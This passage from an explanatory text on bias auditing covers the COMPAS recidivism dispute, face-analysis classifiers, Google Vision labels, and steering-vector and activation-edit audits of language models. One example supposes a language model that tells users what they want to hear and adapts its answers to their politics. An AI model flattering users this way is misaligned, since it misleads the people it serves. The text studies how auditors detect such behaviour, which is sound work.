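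Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested a rule based only on age on the Broward County data, where the median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The rule's rate of false high-risk labels was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, and its rate of false low-risk labels was about 10 points higher for white defendants. COMPAS had larger gaps, so age alone does not seem to account for them. Rudin and colleagues think age and criminal history together might, and they cite earlier work in which a simple model of age and prior crimes had gaps as large as those of COMPAS.

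### Taking the effect of age out of the score

Rudin and colleagues also challenged ProPublica's second finding. ProPublica used a regression that assumed each extra year of age had the same effect on the score at 20 as at 50. If the score instead falls steeply in early adulthood and then levels off, this regression can predict scores that are too low for the youngest defendants. Black defendants were more often young, so the regression may attribute the difference to race. Shapley values can similarly credit one input with the effect of another when the two are correlated.

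To find out how age affects the score, Rudin and colleagues began with Northpointe's own documentation, which gives the violence score as

$$\text{score} = -w_1\,\text{age} - w_2\,\text{age at first arrest} + w_3\,\text{violence} + w_4\,\text{work and education} + w_5\,\text{noncompliance}.$$

The weights $w$ are secret. The last three terms are subscales, each combining several questionnaire answers by a method Northpointe does not publish. A second score, for crime in general, uses subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and work and education. Neither formula includes race, so if the formulas are complete, race could affect the scores only through the other answers. The reconstruction had five steps.

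1. **Identify the lowest-risk people at each age.** Only the two age terms can lower the score. Someone with no criminal record, whose first arrest is the current one and who gives the lowest-risk answer to everything else, should therefore have the lowest score possible at that age.
2. **Plot every defendant's score against age and look at the lower edge.** This edge should show the effect of age alone. According to the documentation it should be a straight line, but it curves.
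3. **Fit the edge with a few connected straight lines.** The researchers used about 100 people for each score, after removing a handful whose recorded age seemed wrong.
4. **Subtract this age effect from everyone's score.**
5. **Try to predict what is left,** once with race among the predictors and once without it.

Each extra year of age lowered the raw violence score by 0.205 points before the age of about 22, but by only 0.025 points after 48. Northpointe then converts the raw score to a scale of 1 to 10. The next table gives the typical prediction error (root mean square error) in the fifth step for four statistical methods.

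| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues found that race hardly improved the predictions, and concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. When they repeated ProPublica's regression, they too found a large coefficient for race, but they reject the regression's assumption of a linear relationship.

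"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" gives good reasons to think that ProPublica had not established the cause it named, but the paper's own conclusion about race is less secure. Adding race as a predictor reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by 1.5% to 3%, and a small gain in accuracy can hide a noticeable difference between groups. In one comparison, the error fell from 0.572 to 0.562. If the groups were equally large and race were unrelated to the other predictors, that fall would imply an average gap of about 0.21 points between the groups' scores. Being almost four years younger raises the general score of a defendant under 33 by the same amount.

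Even a gap of that size would not show that COMPAS responds to race, because race could stand in for answers the researchers did not have. Their data covered 15 of the 40 questionnaire items behind the subscales, and none of the 22 items on substance abuse, work and education. One missing item asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues had criticised earlier reconstructions of COMPAS because missing answers correlated with age could distort the estimated effect of age. Missing answers correlated with race could distort their own test in the same way. They acknowledge that COMPAS may rely heavily on socioeconomic questions, since criminal history explained surprisingly little of what was left after they removed the effect of age.

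The age curve also assumes that, at most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully only for criminal involvement. If few 18-year-olds give the lowest-risk answers about work and education, for example, the lower edge will be too high at that age, making the effect of age look steeper than it is.

Two Northpointe researchers, Jackson and Mendoza, replied in 2020 that the published formula was only an informal description and should not have been read as the exact calculation. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin and colleagues ask whether the real formula might first transform age, for example with connected lines like those they had fitted. If it does, the reply supports their curve over ProPublica's straight line, and outsiders had been relying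 on documentation that left out an important detail.

### What remained of ProPublica's case

Rudin and colleagues argue that the problems with ProPublica's regression also invalidate its first finding, about error rates. ProPublica ran the regression because it thought a fair comparison should account for age and criminal history, and the error rates account for neither. The error rates therefore cannot prove that race caused the scores. But they still correctly describe what happened to defendants in Broward County, and a defender of ProPublica could abandon the regression and still object to a score that makes such errors. A better regression cannot settle whether it is fair for a score to count youth against someone. Rudin and colleagues point out that any policy aimed at young people will disproportionately affect black people.

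Both sides worked from records of scores that Northpointe's COMPAS software had already produced. Neither had black-box access, which would have let them choose the inputs. With that access, an auditor could submit the same questionnaire with the age set to 20, 30 and 40 to see whether the score changes linearly with age. Changing the answer about jobs would show how much that answer affects the score. The auditor would also need data on how black and white defendants answer that question to work out how much it contributes to the gap between their scores.

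Such queries could also help individuals. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who was refused parole and later found a mistake on his COMPAS form. He could not get the decision changed, because he could not show the mistake had affected his score. Running the software again with the corrected answer would have shown whether it had. They also found a man with 40 prior charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who received the lowest possible violence score. They suspect that someone entered his record incorrectly or left it out, but only Northpointe could check. If such mistakes are common, they affect ProPublica's analysis as well as the reconstruction.

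COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* is a recent study of how well it works in one jail.

### Face analysis: skin colour or hair length?

In the COMPAS dispute, critics had to remove a rival cause by calculation. With images, researchers can try to remove it from the picture.

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, their collection of portraits of politicians from six national parliaments in Africa and Scandinavia. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the systems were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men, while error rates for darker-skinned women exceeded 30%. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported in 2019 that the companies had since updated their systems and greatly reduced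 the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Publishing the disparity seems to have prompted this improvement, although nobody had yet separated the effect of skin colour from that of other features that varied with it in the portraits.

Hair length was correlated with skin colour in the benchmark, where almost no light-skinned women had short hair. Suppose a system misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, it will misclassify 17% of the dark-skinned women and 6.5% of the light-skinned women. Someone who compares only these two figures may wrongly blame skin colour.

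In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues tried to separate the two with artificial faces. All four researchers listed an affiliation with Amazon Web Services, which sells face-analysis software.

1. They used StyleGAN2, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, to generate 5,000 faces. Paid annotators rated each one for attributes such as gender, skin colour, age and hair length.
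2. For each attribute, they worked out how to change the list of numbers so that this attribute would change and the others would stay about the same. Without that precaution, shortening a woman's hair also made her face look more masculine.
3. From each of 1,000 starting faces, they made eight versions that covered every combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.
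4. Annotators rated these images too. The researchers removed those that looked fake or fell between two categories, along with children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.
5. They ran gender classifiers on the images and counted an error when a classifier disagreed with the annotators.

They trained two classifiers on different collections of photographs instead of testing commercial systems, because a company can change its system at any time and nobody could then repeat the experiment. On a copy of the parliament benchmark, both classifiers made significantly more errors on dark-skinned women than on the other groups, as the commercial systems had.

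On the artificial faces, the classifiers again made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones. But among people of the same gender and hair length, changing the skin colour made no consistent difference. To account for differences that remained between the images, Balakrishnan and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j,$$

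where $p$ is the probability of an error and $x_j$ is 1 if the face has attribute $j$ and 0 if it does not. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates the effect of that attribute while the others stay fixed. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup had significant effects, and skin colour had a negligible one.

The two explanations lead to different repairs. An engineer who blames skin colour would add photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and of more children and perhaps older people.

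### Do artificial faces isolate skin colour?

Changing one attribute of an artificial face can change others by accident. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard. A beard makes a man easier to recognise as male, which may be why longer hair did not increase errors for men.

A second unintended change affects the main result more directly. Editing an image of a dark-skinned man to show a woman tended to add earrings. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign that someone is a woman, the earrings would have helped them classify dark-skinned women in particular, and could have hidden a real effect of skin colour. The annotators had not rated earrings, so the regression could not correct for this.

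Another weakness is how the study defined a correct answer. Artificial people have no actual gender, so Balakrishnan and colleagues used the gender that annotators perceived. If annotators and classifiers both tend to mistake dark-skinned women with short hair for men, the test counts the shared mistake as correct. Removing faces of ambiguous gender may also have removed many of the cases in which skin colour changes the classifier's answer.

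The annotators also judged skin colour by eye. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) found such ratings subjective and somewhat inconsistent between observers. This matters less here because the researchers compared only clearly light with clearly dark skin.

Race also covers more than skin colour, though Barrett et al. (2023) found that a significant number of computer-vision papers conflate the two. Darkening a face while keeping its other features tests only colour, so it would miss errors caused by face shapes or hairstyles that are more common among black women. StyleGAN2 was trained mostly on photographs of white people, so it may not have produced those features often enough to test them.

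The experiment gives good evidence that hair length can create an apparent effect of skin colour in the parliament benchmark, at least for the two classifiers tested. It gives much weaker evidence about the commercial systems of 2017, which may have made the same errors for other reasons. Even when hair length explains the disparity, the women are still misclassified. The system in the example above gets 17% of the dark-skinned women wrong, and will keep doing so for any similar group until someone fixes how it handles short hair.

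### Google's image labels

In April 2020, an outsider tested Google Vision Cloud, a commercial online service that labels what pictures show, by changing one of its inputs. Kayser-Bril (2020) reported in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* that the service returned the label "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar picture of a light-skinned person.

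Two photographs can differ in many ways besides skin colour, so the more informative test used the same photograph twice, once unaltered and once with a light overlay on the hand. With the overlay, the label "gun" disappeared. Kayser-Bril, in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, gives the new label as "tool", while *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* gives it as "monocular".

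This was an input intervention, so it shows that something about the overlay changed the label. The overlay lightened the skin, but it also covered the skin's texture and changed the contrast between the hand and the thermometer. Further tests with a blue or green patch, or with a dark overlay on a light hand, would have helped to separate these possible causes. With only one photograph, nobody could say how often the service would make the same mistake.

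A study of skin-cancer software, recounted by Sani and colleagues, compared pictures of the same skin lesions with and without violet marks. It found that the marks significantly affected how likely a commercial neural network was to call a lesion cancerous. The comparison was cleaner because the researchers had many pairs of pictures and did not have to imitate the change with an overlay.

Google apologised and called the result unacceptable, but said its service had mislabeled objects as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and that it had found "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". This finding does not contradict the overlay test, because skin colour can affect the label of one picture without making a difference on average over many. The statement that Kayser-Bril quotes includes no figures, and outsiders could not check what Google had tested.

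Kayser-Bril later ran more tests, described in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. In most cases, a dark overlay on a cartoon character's skin made Google's service label the character as an animal. These tests covered several pictures and darkened the skin instead of lightening it, so they strengthen the case that the service responded to skin colour. But they used drawings and a different label, so they do not show how often the service mistook harmless objects for guns.

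Even a perfect overlay test would not show why the service came to respond this way. Kayser-Bril quotes Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, who thinks most such associations come from the training data, which poorly paid workers label in a hurry. In a later article, he lists other possible causes, including too few pictures of black people and developers who did not aim for fairness. He concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. Such an audit would need outside-the-box access, because queries cannot show what the training data contained.

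Google could make its repair without knowing the cause. The company adjusted the confidence scores, and according to Kayser-Bril the service now displays "gun" only when its confidence is very high. This might leave the effect of skin colour in place. Suppose that the service was 70% confident of a gun when the hand was dark and 50% confident when it was light, and displayed any label above 60%. Only the picture with the dark hand would get the label "gun". If Google raised the cut-off to 90%, neither picture would get it, but skin colour would still change the confidence by 20 points. An auditor would need the confidence scores to find this effect, because the labels would no longer differ.

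## Whether access to a model's internals finds causes that queries miss

Google's confidence scores could have revealed an effect of skin colour that its labels no longer showed. Casper and colleagues think auditors need to see much more than such scores. They argue that an auditor with white-box access can study how the model represents abstract concepts and use those concepts, as well as the inputs, to explain a decision.

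Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that it answers conservatives and liberals differently. She can query the model and compare its answers in many pairs of conversations, but if she finds no difference, that result covers only the conversations she tried. If she has access to the activations, she can train a classifier to detect from them whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier can't do this, the model has apparently kept no record of the user's politics and can't adapt its answers to them. Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than any set of examples.

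The argument is sound, but it helps only if the classifier fails. A model that reads a user's account of how she voted will probably represent her politics, if only to follow the conversation. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor learns that the model has this information, but not whether it affects the answers. Even a failure may only mean that the classifier was too simple, or that the auditor trained it on the wrong examples. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

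Gradient-based explanations are another claimed advantage of white-box access, but these attribution maps often failed to reveal planted signals. A better way to use the internals is to change a concept inside the model and see whether the decision changes.

### Building and applying a steering vector

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned this idea into an audit for bias. Each layer of a language model converts a text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. A steering vector is one of these directions. Moving the activations along a gender vector should make the model respond as if the text described a more feminine or more masculine person, even though the text is unchanged.

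They build the vector in four steps.

1. Collect texts that express the concept to different degrees. For gender, they used sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect common stereotypes. For race, they used texts in African American Language, a dialect that many African Americans speak, and versions of the same texts in the mainstream English of white Americans.
2. Measure how strongly the model associates each text with one end of the concept rather than the other, such as female rather than male.
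3. Subtract the average activations for neutral texts from those for each text, then combine the results, giving more weight to texts with stronger associations. This produces one direction for each layer.
4. Use a separate set of texts to choose the best layer and to set the length of the vector.

To apply the vector, they first remove whatever signal the input already carries, then add a chosen amount:

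$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda v, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar{h}_0)\cdot\hat{v}.$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\bar{h}_0$ is the average activation for neutral texts, $v$ is the steering vector and $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. $\rho$ measures how far the input already lies along that direction, and $\lambda$ sets the steering strength.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, the neutral average is (0, 0), $\hat{v}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $v$ is twice as long. An activation of (5, 5) has $\rho = 7$. Subtracting 7 times $\hat{v}$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no gender signal. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 then gives (1.4, 0.2), and −0.5 gives (0.2, −1.4). The rest of the model computes its decision from the new point as usual.

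Cyberey and colleagues do this for eleven values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 and fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the bias score. They remove any explicit mention of gender and race from the prompt so that the changes in output come from the steering.

### Credit scores and convictions

The study tested six open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Three were general-purpose models, and the other three were adapted for law, finance or medicine.

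In the credit task, a model rated 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad risks. The standard input test changed the gender recorded in the profile. The table gives the resulting difference in the probability of a "bad" rating, in percentage points. Negative numbers favour women. The second steering vector comes from a different collection of texts.

| Model | Recorded gender changed | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector | Strongly gendered names |
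|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Ministral | −1.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Finance model | +1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −1.8 |

Steering showed a much larger effect than the input test for Llama 3.1, and an effect in the opposite direction for the finance model. It made little difference for Qwen 2.5.

In the judicial task, the models decided whether to convict a defendant when the only evidence was a transcript of something the defendant had said. The standard input test used 500 pairs of statements, each pair with the same meaning but one statement in each of the two dialects. Here a positive number means more convictions for black defendants.

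| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Legal model | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Changing the dialect had little effect, but steering towards the black end of the race vector made every model convict more often. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering can expose a dependence on race that input tests miss. They also consider steering more consistent, because the two vectors always produced effects in the same direction in this task. The size of the effect was less stable, falling from 19.7 to 4.6 points for the legal model with the second vector.

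The results for stated race complicate this conclusion, because all four models convicted much less often when the prompt said that the speaker was black. This effect was in the opposite direction to the steering effect, and it was larger in three of the four models. Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement between the two input tests as a sign that such tests are unreliable. But each test may have measured its own effect correctly, since a model can respond differently to a dialect and to an explicit statement of race. An auditor who relied on steering alone would have missed the largest effect in most rows of the table.

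The result was similar in a simulated college admissions task. Qwen 2.5 gave black applicants an advantage of 3.2 points when the prompt stated their race as well as their name, but the advantages measured with the two steering vectors were only 0.9 and 0.1 points. Most other results for admissions, and for a task with medical exam questions, were small under both methods. Cyberey and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that steering doesn't produce the appearance of bias everywhere.

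### The check with gendered names

Cyberey and colleagues returned to changing inputs to check whether the steering results reflected real behaviour. They removed the gender field from the credit profiles and added first names, grouped by the share of American babies with each name who were girls. The last column of the credit table shows the gap between the most feminine and most masculine names.

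For Llama 3.1, the names produced a gap of 4.3 points, close to the steering result and six times the effect of the gender field. For the finance model, the names produced an effect in the opposite direction from the original input test and in the same direction as steering. This is good evidence that the steering vector captured something that can affect decisions about realistic applicants.

But the agreement depends heavily on the choice of names. For Llama 3.1, the gap fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points when Cyberey and colleagues added names that were slightly less exclusive to one gender. An effect of gender alone would probably not shrink so quickly. Names that parents give only to girls or only to boys may also differ from other names in popularity or ethnic origin, so this test, like some other edits, may change more than the intended concept.

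The check also needed only black-box access, since better-chosen inputs were enough to find the effect. Auditors were swapping names long before anyone steered a model. In this case, looking inside the model mainly gave the auditors a reason to doubt their first clean result and test again.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used queries to find a hiring bias in language models and then used the models' internals to investigate its cause. They asked models to screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap between black and white candidates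 grew from 2 to 11 percentage points for the open model Mistral Small 24B, in favour of black candidates. Three leading commercial models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered with a plain yes or no.

Here, queries with more realistic prompts found the bias that earlier queries had missed. Queries also helped to test an explanation for it. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's language about diversity had caused the bias, but when they deleted that language from the prompts, the bias hardly changed.

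The researchers then edited the activations of four open models. They found a race direction and a gender direction from a separate set of artificial examples, much as one builds a steering vector. At every layer, they moved the activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5.

Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. It is hard to tell from queries alone whether race explains this preference, because the colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach. But editing the race direction inside the models greatly reduced the preference, even though the researchers had built that direction from examples unrelated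 to these colleges. This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and that the inference affected their decisions.

An auditor without white-box access could have tried many more colleges to separate race from prestige, but could not have interrupted the inference. This is probably the best evidence that access to internals can identify a cause that queries leave uncertain. It is not proof, because a direction that separates black from white candidates may carry other information. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose edits reduced racial bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt format changed.

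### Internal signals that do not show which inputs matter

Nobody outside the companies could make the same edits to the commercial models. Auditors may instead study an open model and assume that the closed one works the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

Chlenski and colleagues' main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question, they removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, which is an input intervention, and measured how much the log-odds of the model's answer changed. The log-odds are the difference between the log-probabilities of "true" and "false", so calculating them requires the model's output probabilities, which some companies provide. Chlenski and colleagues call this black-box access, though Casper and colleagues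 would class it as grey-box.

For the five open models they could run themselves, they also recorded attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. Researchers often read these weights as a sign of how important each word is to the model. The table gives the median $r^2$ across pairs of models, which ranges from 0, when one model's values don't predict the other's at all, to 1, when they predict them perfectly.

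| Comparison between two models | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Their answers | 0.72 |
| The effects of removing a sentence | 0.45 |
| The effects of removing a word | 0.17 |
| Their average attention to a sentence | 0.90 |
| One model's attention and the effect of removing the sentence in the other | 0.002 |

Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed about which parts of the prompt supported it. Random variation between runs explains almost none of this disagreement. Attention was nearly the same in every open model, but it barely predicted how removing a sentence would change another model's answer. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access–validity inversion" because the signals that require the most access were the least informative about causes.

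Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Attention can't be negative, but removing a sentence can move the answer towards either "true" or "false". When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effect, $r^2$ rose from 0.002 to 0.20. The gap between the first two rows is also partly due to accurate models agreeing on which statements are true. Among true statements that both models judged correctly, agreement on the log-odds fell to 0.21, below the 0.56 for the effects of removing a sentence.

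An open model can still sometimes help predict what influenced a closed model's answer. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of cases where Qwen's own answer depended most heavily on a single sentence, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. In the other cases it was right 47% of the time.

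*Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, states in its abstract that removing inputs captures causal importance "by design". This is true because the paper defines importance as the effect of removing an input, so no internal signal could have done better on this test. The paper also compares internal signals in one model with effects in another. Its results are a strong warning against treating attention as an explanation, or an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. They are not evidence against steering the model under audit, because the paper did not test that.

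### How both results can hold

A short calculation by Chlenski and colleagues helps to explain why queries can be so informative about the inputs an auditor tries. Let $z$ be the model's final activation, and let $u_{\text{true}}$ and $u_{\text{false}}$ be the fixed vectors that it uses to score the two answers. Then

$$\log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z\cdot(u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}).$$

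If removing a sentence changes the final activation by $\Delta z$, it changes the log-odds by $\Delta z\cdot(u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}})$. Any part of $\Delta z$ orthogonal to $u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}$ has no effect on the choice between the two answers. The auditor can calculate the change in log-odds from the output probabilities without knowing $z$. So for any one edit to one input, the auditor can already measure the size of the effect, though white-box access would show how it came about.

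White-box access is more useful when the auditor doesn't know which edit to try. Suppose a lender's language model picks up a gender signal from everything in an application, and each unit of this signal lowers the probability of a "bad" rating by 5 percentage points. Changing the gender field moves the signal by 0.2 units, which lowers the probability by 1 point. Replacing a man's name with a woman's moves it by 0.8 units, which lowers the probability by 4 points. An auditor who steers the signal directly by one unit finds an effect of 5 points, even without thinking to change the name. All three measurements are correct, and they differ because each one changes the signal by a different amount.

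The example also shows why a larger score from steering doesn't necessarily mean that querying underestimated the bias. Cyberey and colleagues based the unit of $\lambda$ on the range of signals in their collection of texts, not in loan applications. They acknowledge that this scale may not suit the inputs in a real audit.

Steering can also miss causes, because an input can affect the decision without moving the activations along the chosen direction. For instance, a developer might train a model to be lenient whenever a prompt states that the defendant is black. Such training could produce the pattern in the judicial task if the model represented those statements along a different direction. An auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box query, so she can use both kinds of evidence.

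### Whether a steered model behaves like the deployed one

A query shows what the deployed model does with a possible input, even an odd one. Steering changes the model's computation, so the output may be one that the deployed model would never produce.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can produce. The result is less damaging than it sounds, because all possible prompts can be listed one by one while activations vary continuously, so even a tiny push will almost certainly miss every state that a prompt can produce. For an audit, it matters more whether the steered state is close to one that a real application would produce, which the paper leaves to future work.

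Cyberey and colleagues offer some evidence that steering left the models' weighing of other features largely unchanged. They calculated how much of the variation in credit ratings came from each of the most important other features, such as credit history and length of employment. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names to the profiles changed them by up to 0.07. These results don't show that the amount of steering was realistic, or that the vector contained only gender.

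An auditor could check the size of the push by measuring how far apart real applications from men and women are along the vector, and steering only within that range. Cyberey and colleagues did something similar when they measured where first names lie along the gender vector. The positions correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of people with each name who are female. But they took these measurements while the model was completing a sentence about the name's gender, which probably produces a stronger signal than a name at the top of a loan application. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions would also help, by showing how much the ratings change when the push has nothing to do with gender.

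Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint instead of towards an extreme, so their edit was less likely to push them to unrealistic values. It still lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and a cruder edit left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. If a company deployed the edited model, an auditor could query it directly.

Otherwise, the most convincing check is to look for realistic inputs that reproduce the effect, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names. If an auditor finds them, she can establish the effect from queries alone, without relying on steering. If she doesn't, the model may depend on the concept only in states that no applicant will ever cause, or she may not have found the right inputs yet.

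## What an audit for bias may conclude from queries

An auditor who has measured an effect with queries still has to say what it means. The claim "this model is biased against women" could refer to any of three findings:

- **A disparity.** The model selects a smaller share of women than of men.
- **A response to sex.** Changing an applicant's recorded sex, and nothing else, changes the model's decision.
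- **A reason for one decision.** The model rejected a particular woman because of her sex.

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. **Disparate treatment** means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, such as sex or race. **Disparate impact** means applying a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, without sufficient justification.

A disparity is the starting point for a claim of disparate impact, but an employer can defend the rule by showing that the job requires it. If changing the sex in a query changes the model's output, that is strong evidence of disparate treatment, but an unchanged output doesn't rule it out, because disparate treatment usually depends on motive. A manager who chooses a neutral-looking rule to keep women out has also discriminated, and an auditor can't learn that motive by querying the model.

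### A hiring model that ignores sex

Suppose a hiring model receives each applicant's sex and whether they have a career gap, and it selects everyone without a gap. If 500 of 1,000 male applicants and 350 of 1,000 female applicants have no gap, the model selects 50% of men and 35% of women.

The ratio of these rates is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb works badly for small groups. If 20 men and 20 women applied and the model selected 10 men and 7 women, the ratio would also be 0.70, but chance could easily produce a difference of three people. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

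The auditor then changes the recorded sex on all 2,000 applications and resubmits them, and no decision changes. If these applicants were a random sample from a much larger pool, she could say with 95% confidence that the swap would change at most about 0.15% of decisions in that pool. In this example she can be certain, because she can try all four combinations of the two yes-or-no inputs.

Shapley values give two different answers, depending on how the analyst fills in missing features. The average selection rate is 42.5%. In the conditional version, learning that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected chance of selection to 35%, a fall of 7.5 percentage points. Learning her sex after her career history changes nothing. Her sex therefore gets a score of

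$$\phi_{\text{sex}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.35 - 0.425) + 0\bigr] = -0.0375.$$

Every woman, including those the model selects, gets this score of −3.75 points, and every man gets +3.75. In the marginal version, sex gets a score of zero for everyone.

| Audit | Result | Does the model pass? | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare selection rates | Ratio of 0.70 | No | Change the career-gap rule or show that the job requires it |
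| Swap the recorded sex | No decision changes | Yes | None |
| Conditional attribution | Sex counts against every woman | No | Remove sex from the inputs |
| Marginal attribution | Sex has no effect | Yes | None |

The conditional attribution suggests removing the sex field, which would not change any decision. The model would still select 500 men and 350 women. But sex would no longer be on the list of features, so the whole score would go to the career gap and the explanation would make the model appear free of sex bias.

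Comparing the selection rates suggests a better remedy but doesn't show how to carry it out. For that, the auditor needs to know which input produces the disparity, and she can find out by querying the model. Changing the career-gap field always changes the decision and changing the sex field never does, so the disparity comes entirely from the difference in career gaps. The employer might then look at why people have gaps. Suppose 100 of the women and 20 of the men with gaps have them only because of parental leave. If the model ignored those gaps, it would select 450 women and 520 men, a ratio of 0.87.

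Whether the employer should keep the original rule depends partly on whether people with career gaps do the job worse. The model's outputs only show that it rejects people with gaps, so answering this question requires evidence about job performance.

The reason for an individual decision is easy to find here. If the model rejects a woman with a career gap, one query shows that she would have been selected without the gap, and another shows that changing her recorded sex would have made no difference. "You have a career gap" correctly explains what the model did, as it would for a man with a gap. But neither of them would learn from it that the rule excludes 65% of women and 50% of men. And if she left work to look after a baby when a man in her position would have kept his job, her sex contributed to her rejection in the everyday sense, but queries can't establish that.

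### Equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment

The employer could also bring the ratio up to 1.00 by having the model use sex. Suppose the application also records the length of a gap, and 150 of the women with gaps were away for less than six months. If the model selects these women as well as everyone without a gap, it will select 500 women and 500 men. It will then pass the comparison of selection rates, which the old model failed. But changing "woman" to "man" on any of those 150 applications will turn an acceptance into a rejection, so the new model will fail the audit that changes only the applicant's sex, which the old model passed.

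Casper and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still be biased in how it reaches its decisions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) call this procedural bias in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In their example, two loan applicants who differ only in their group both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them.

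Swapping an applicant's group can fail to reveal bias if the auditor looks only at decisions. Suppose a lender approves scores of 50 or more and calculates the score as 2 × income − 3 × debt for one group and 2 × income − 4 × debt for the other, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 scores 90 in the first group and 80 in the second, and gets the loan either way. With an income of 42 and the same debt, the scores are 54 and 44, so the outcome depends on the group. The auditor needs to compare the scores or include applicants close to the cut-off.

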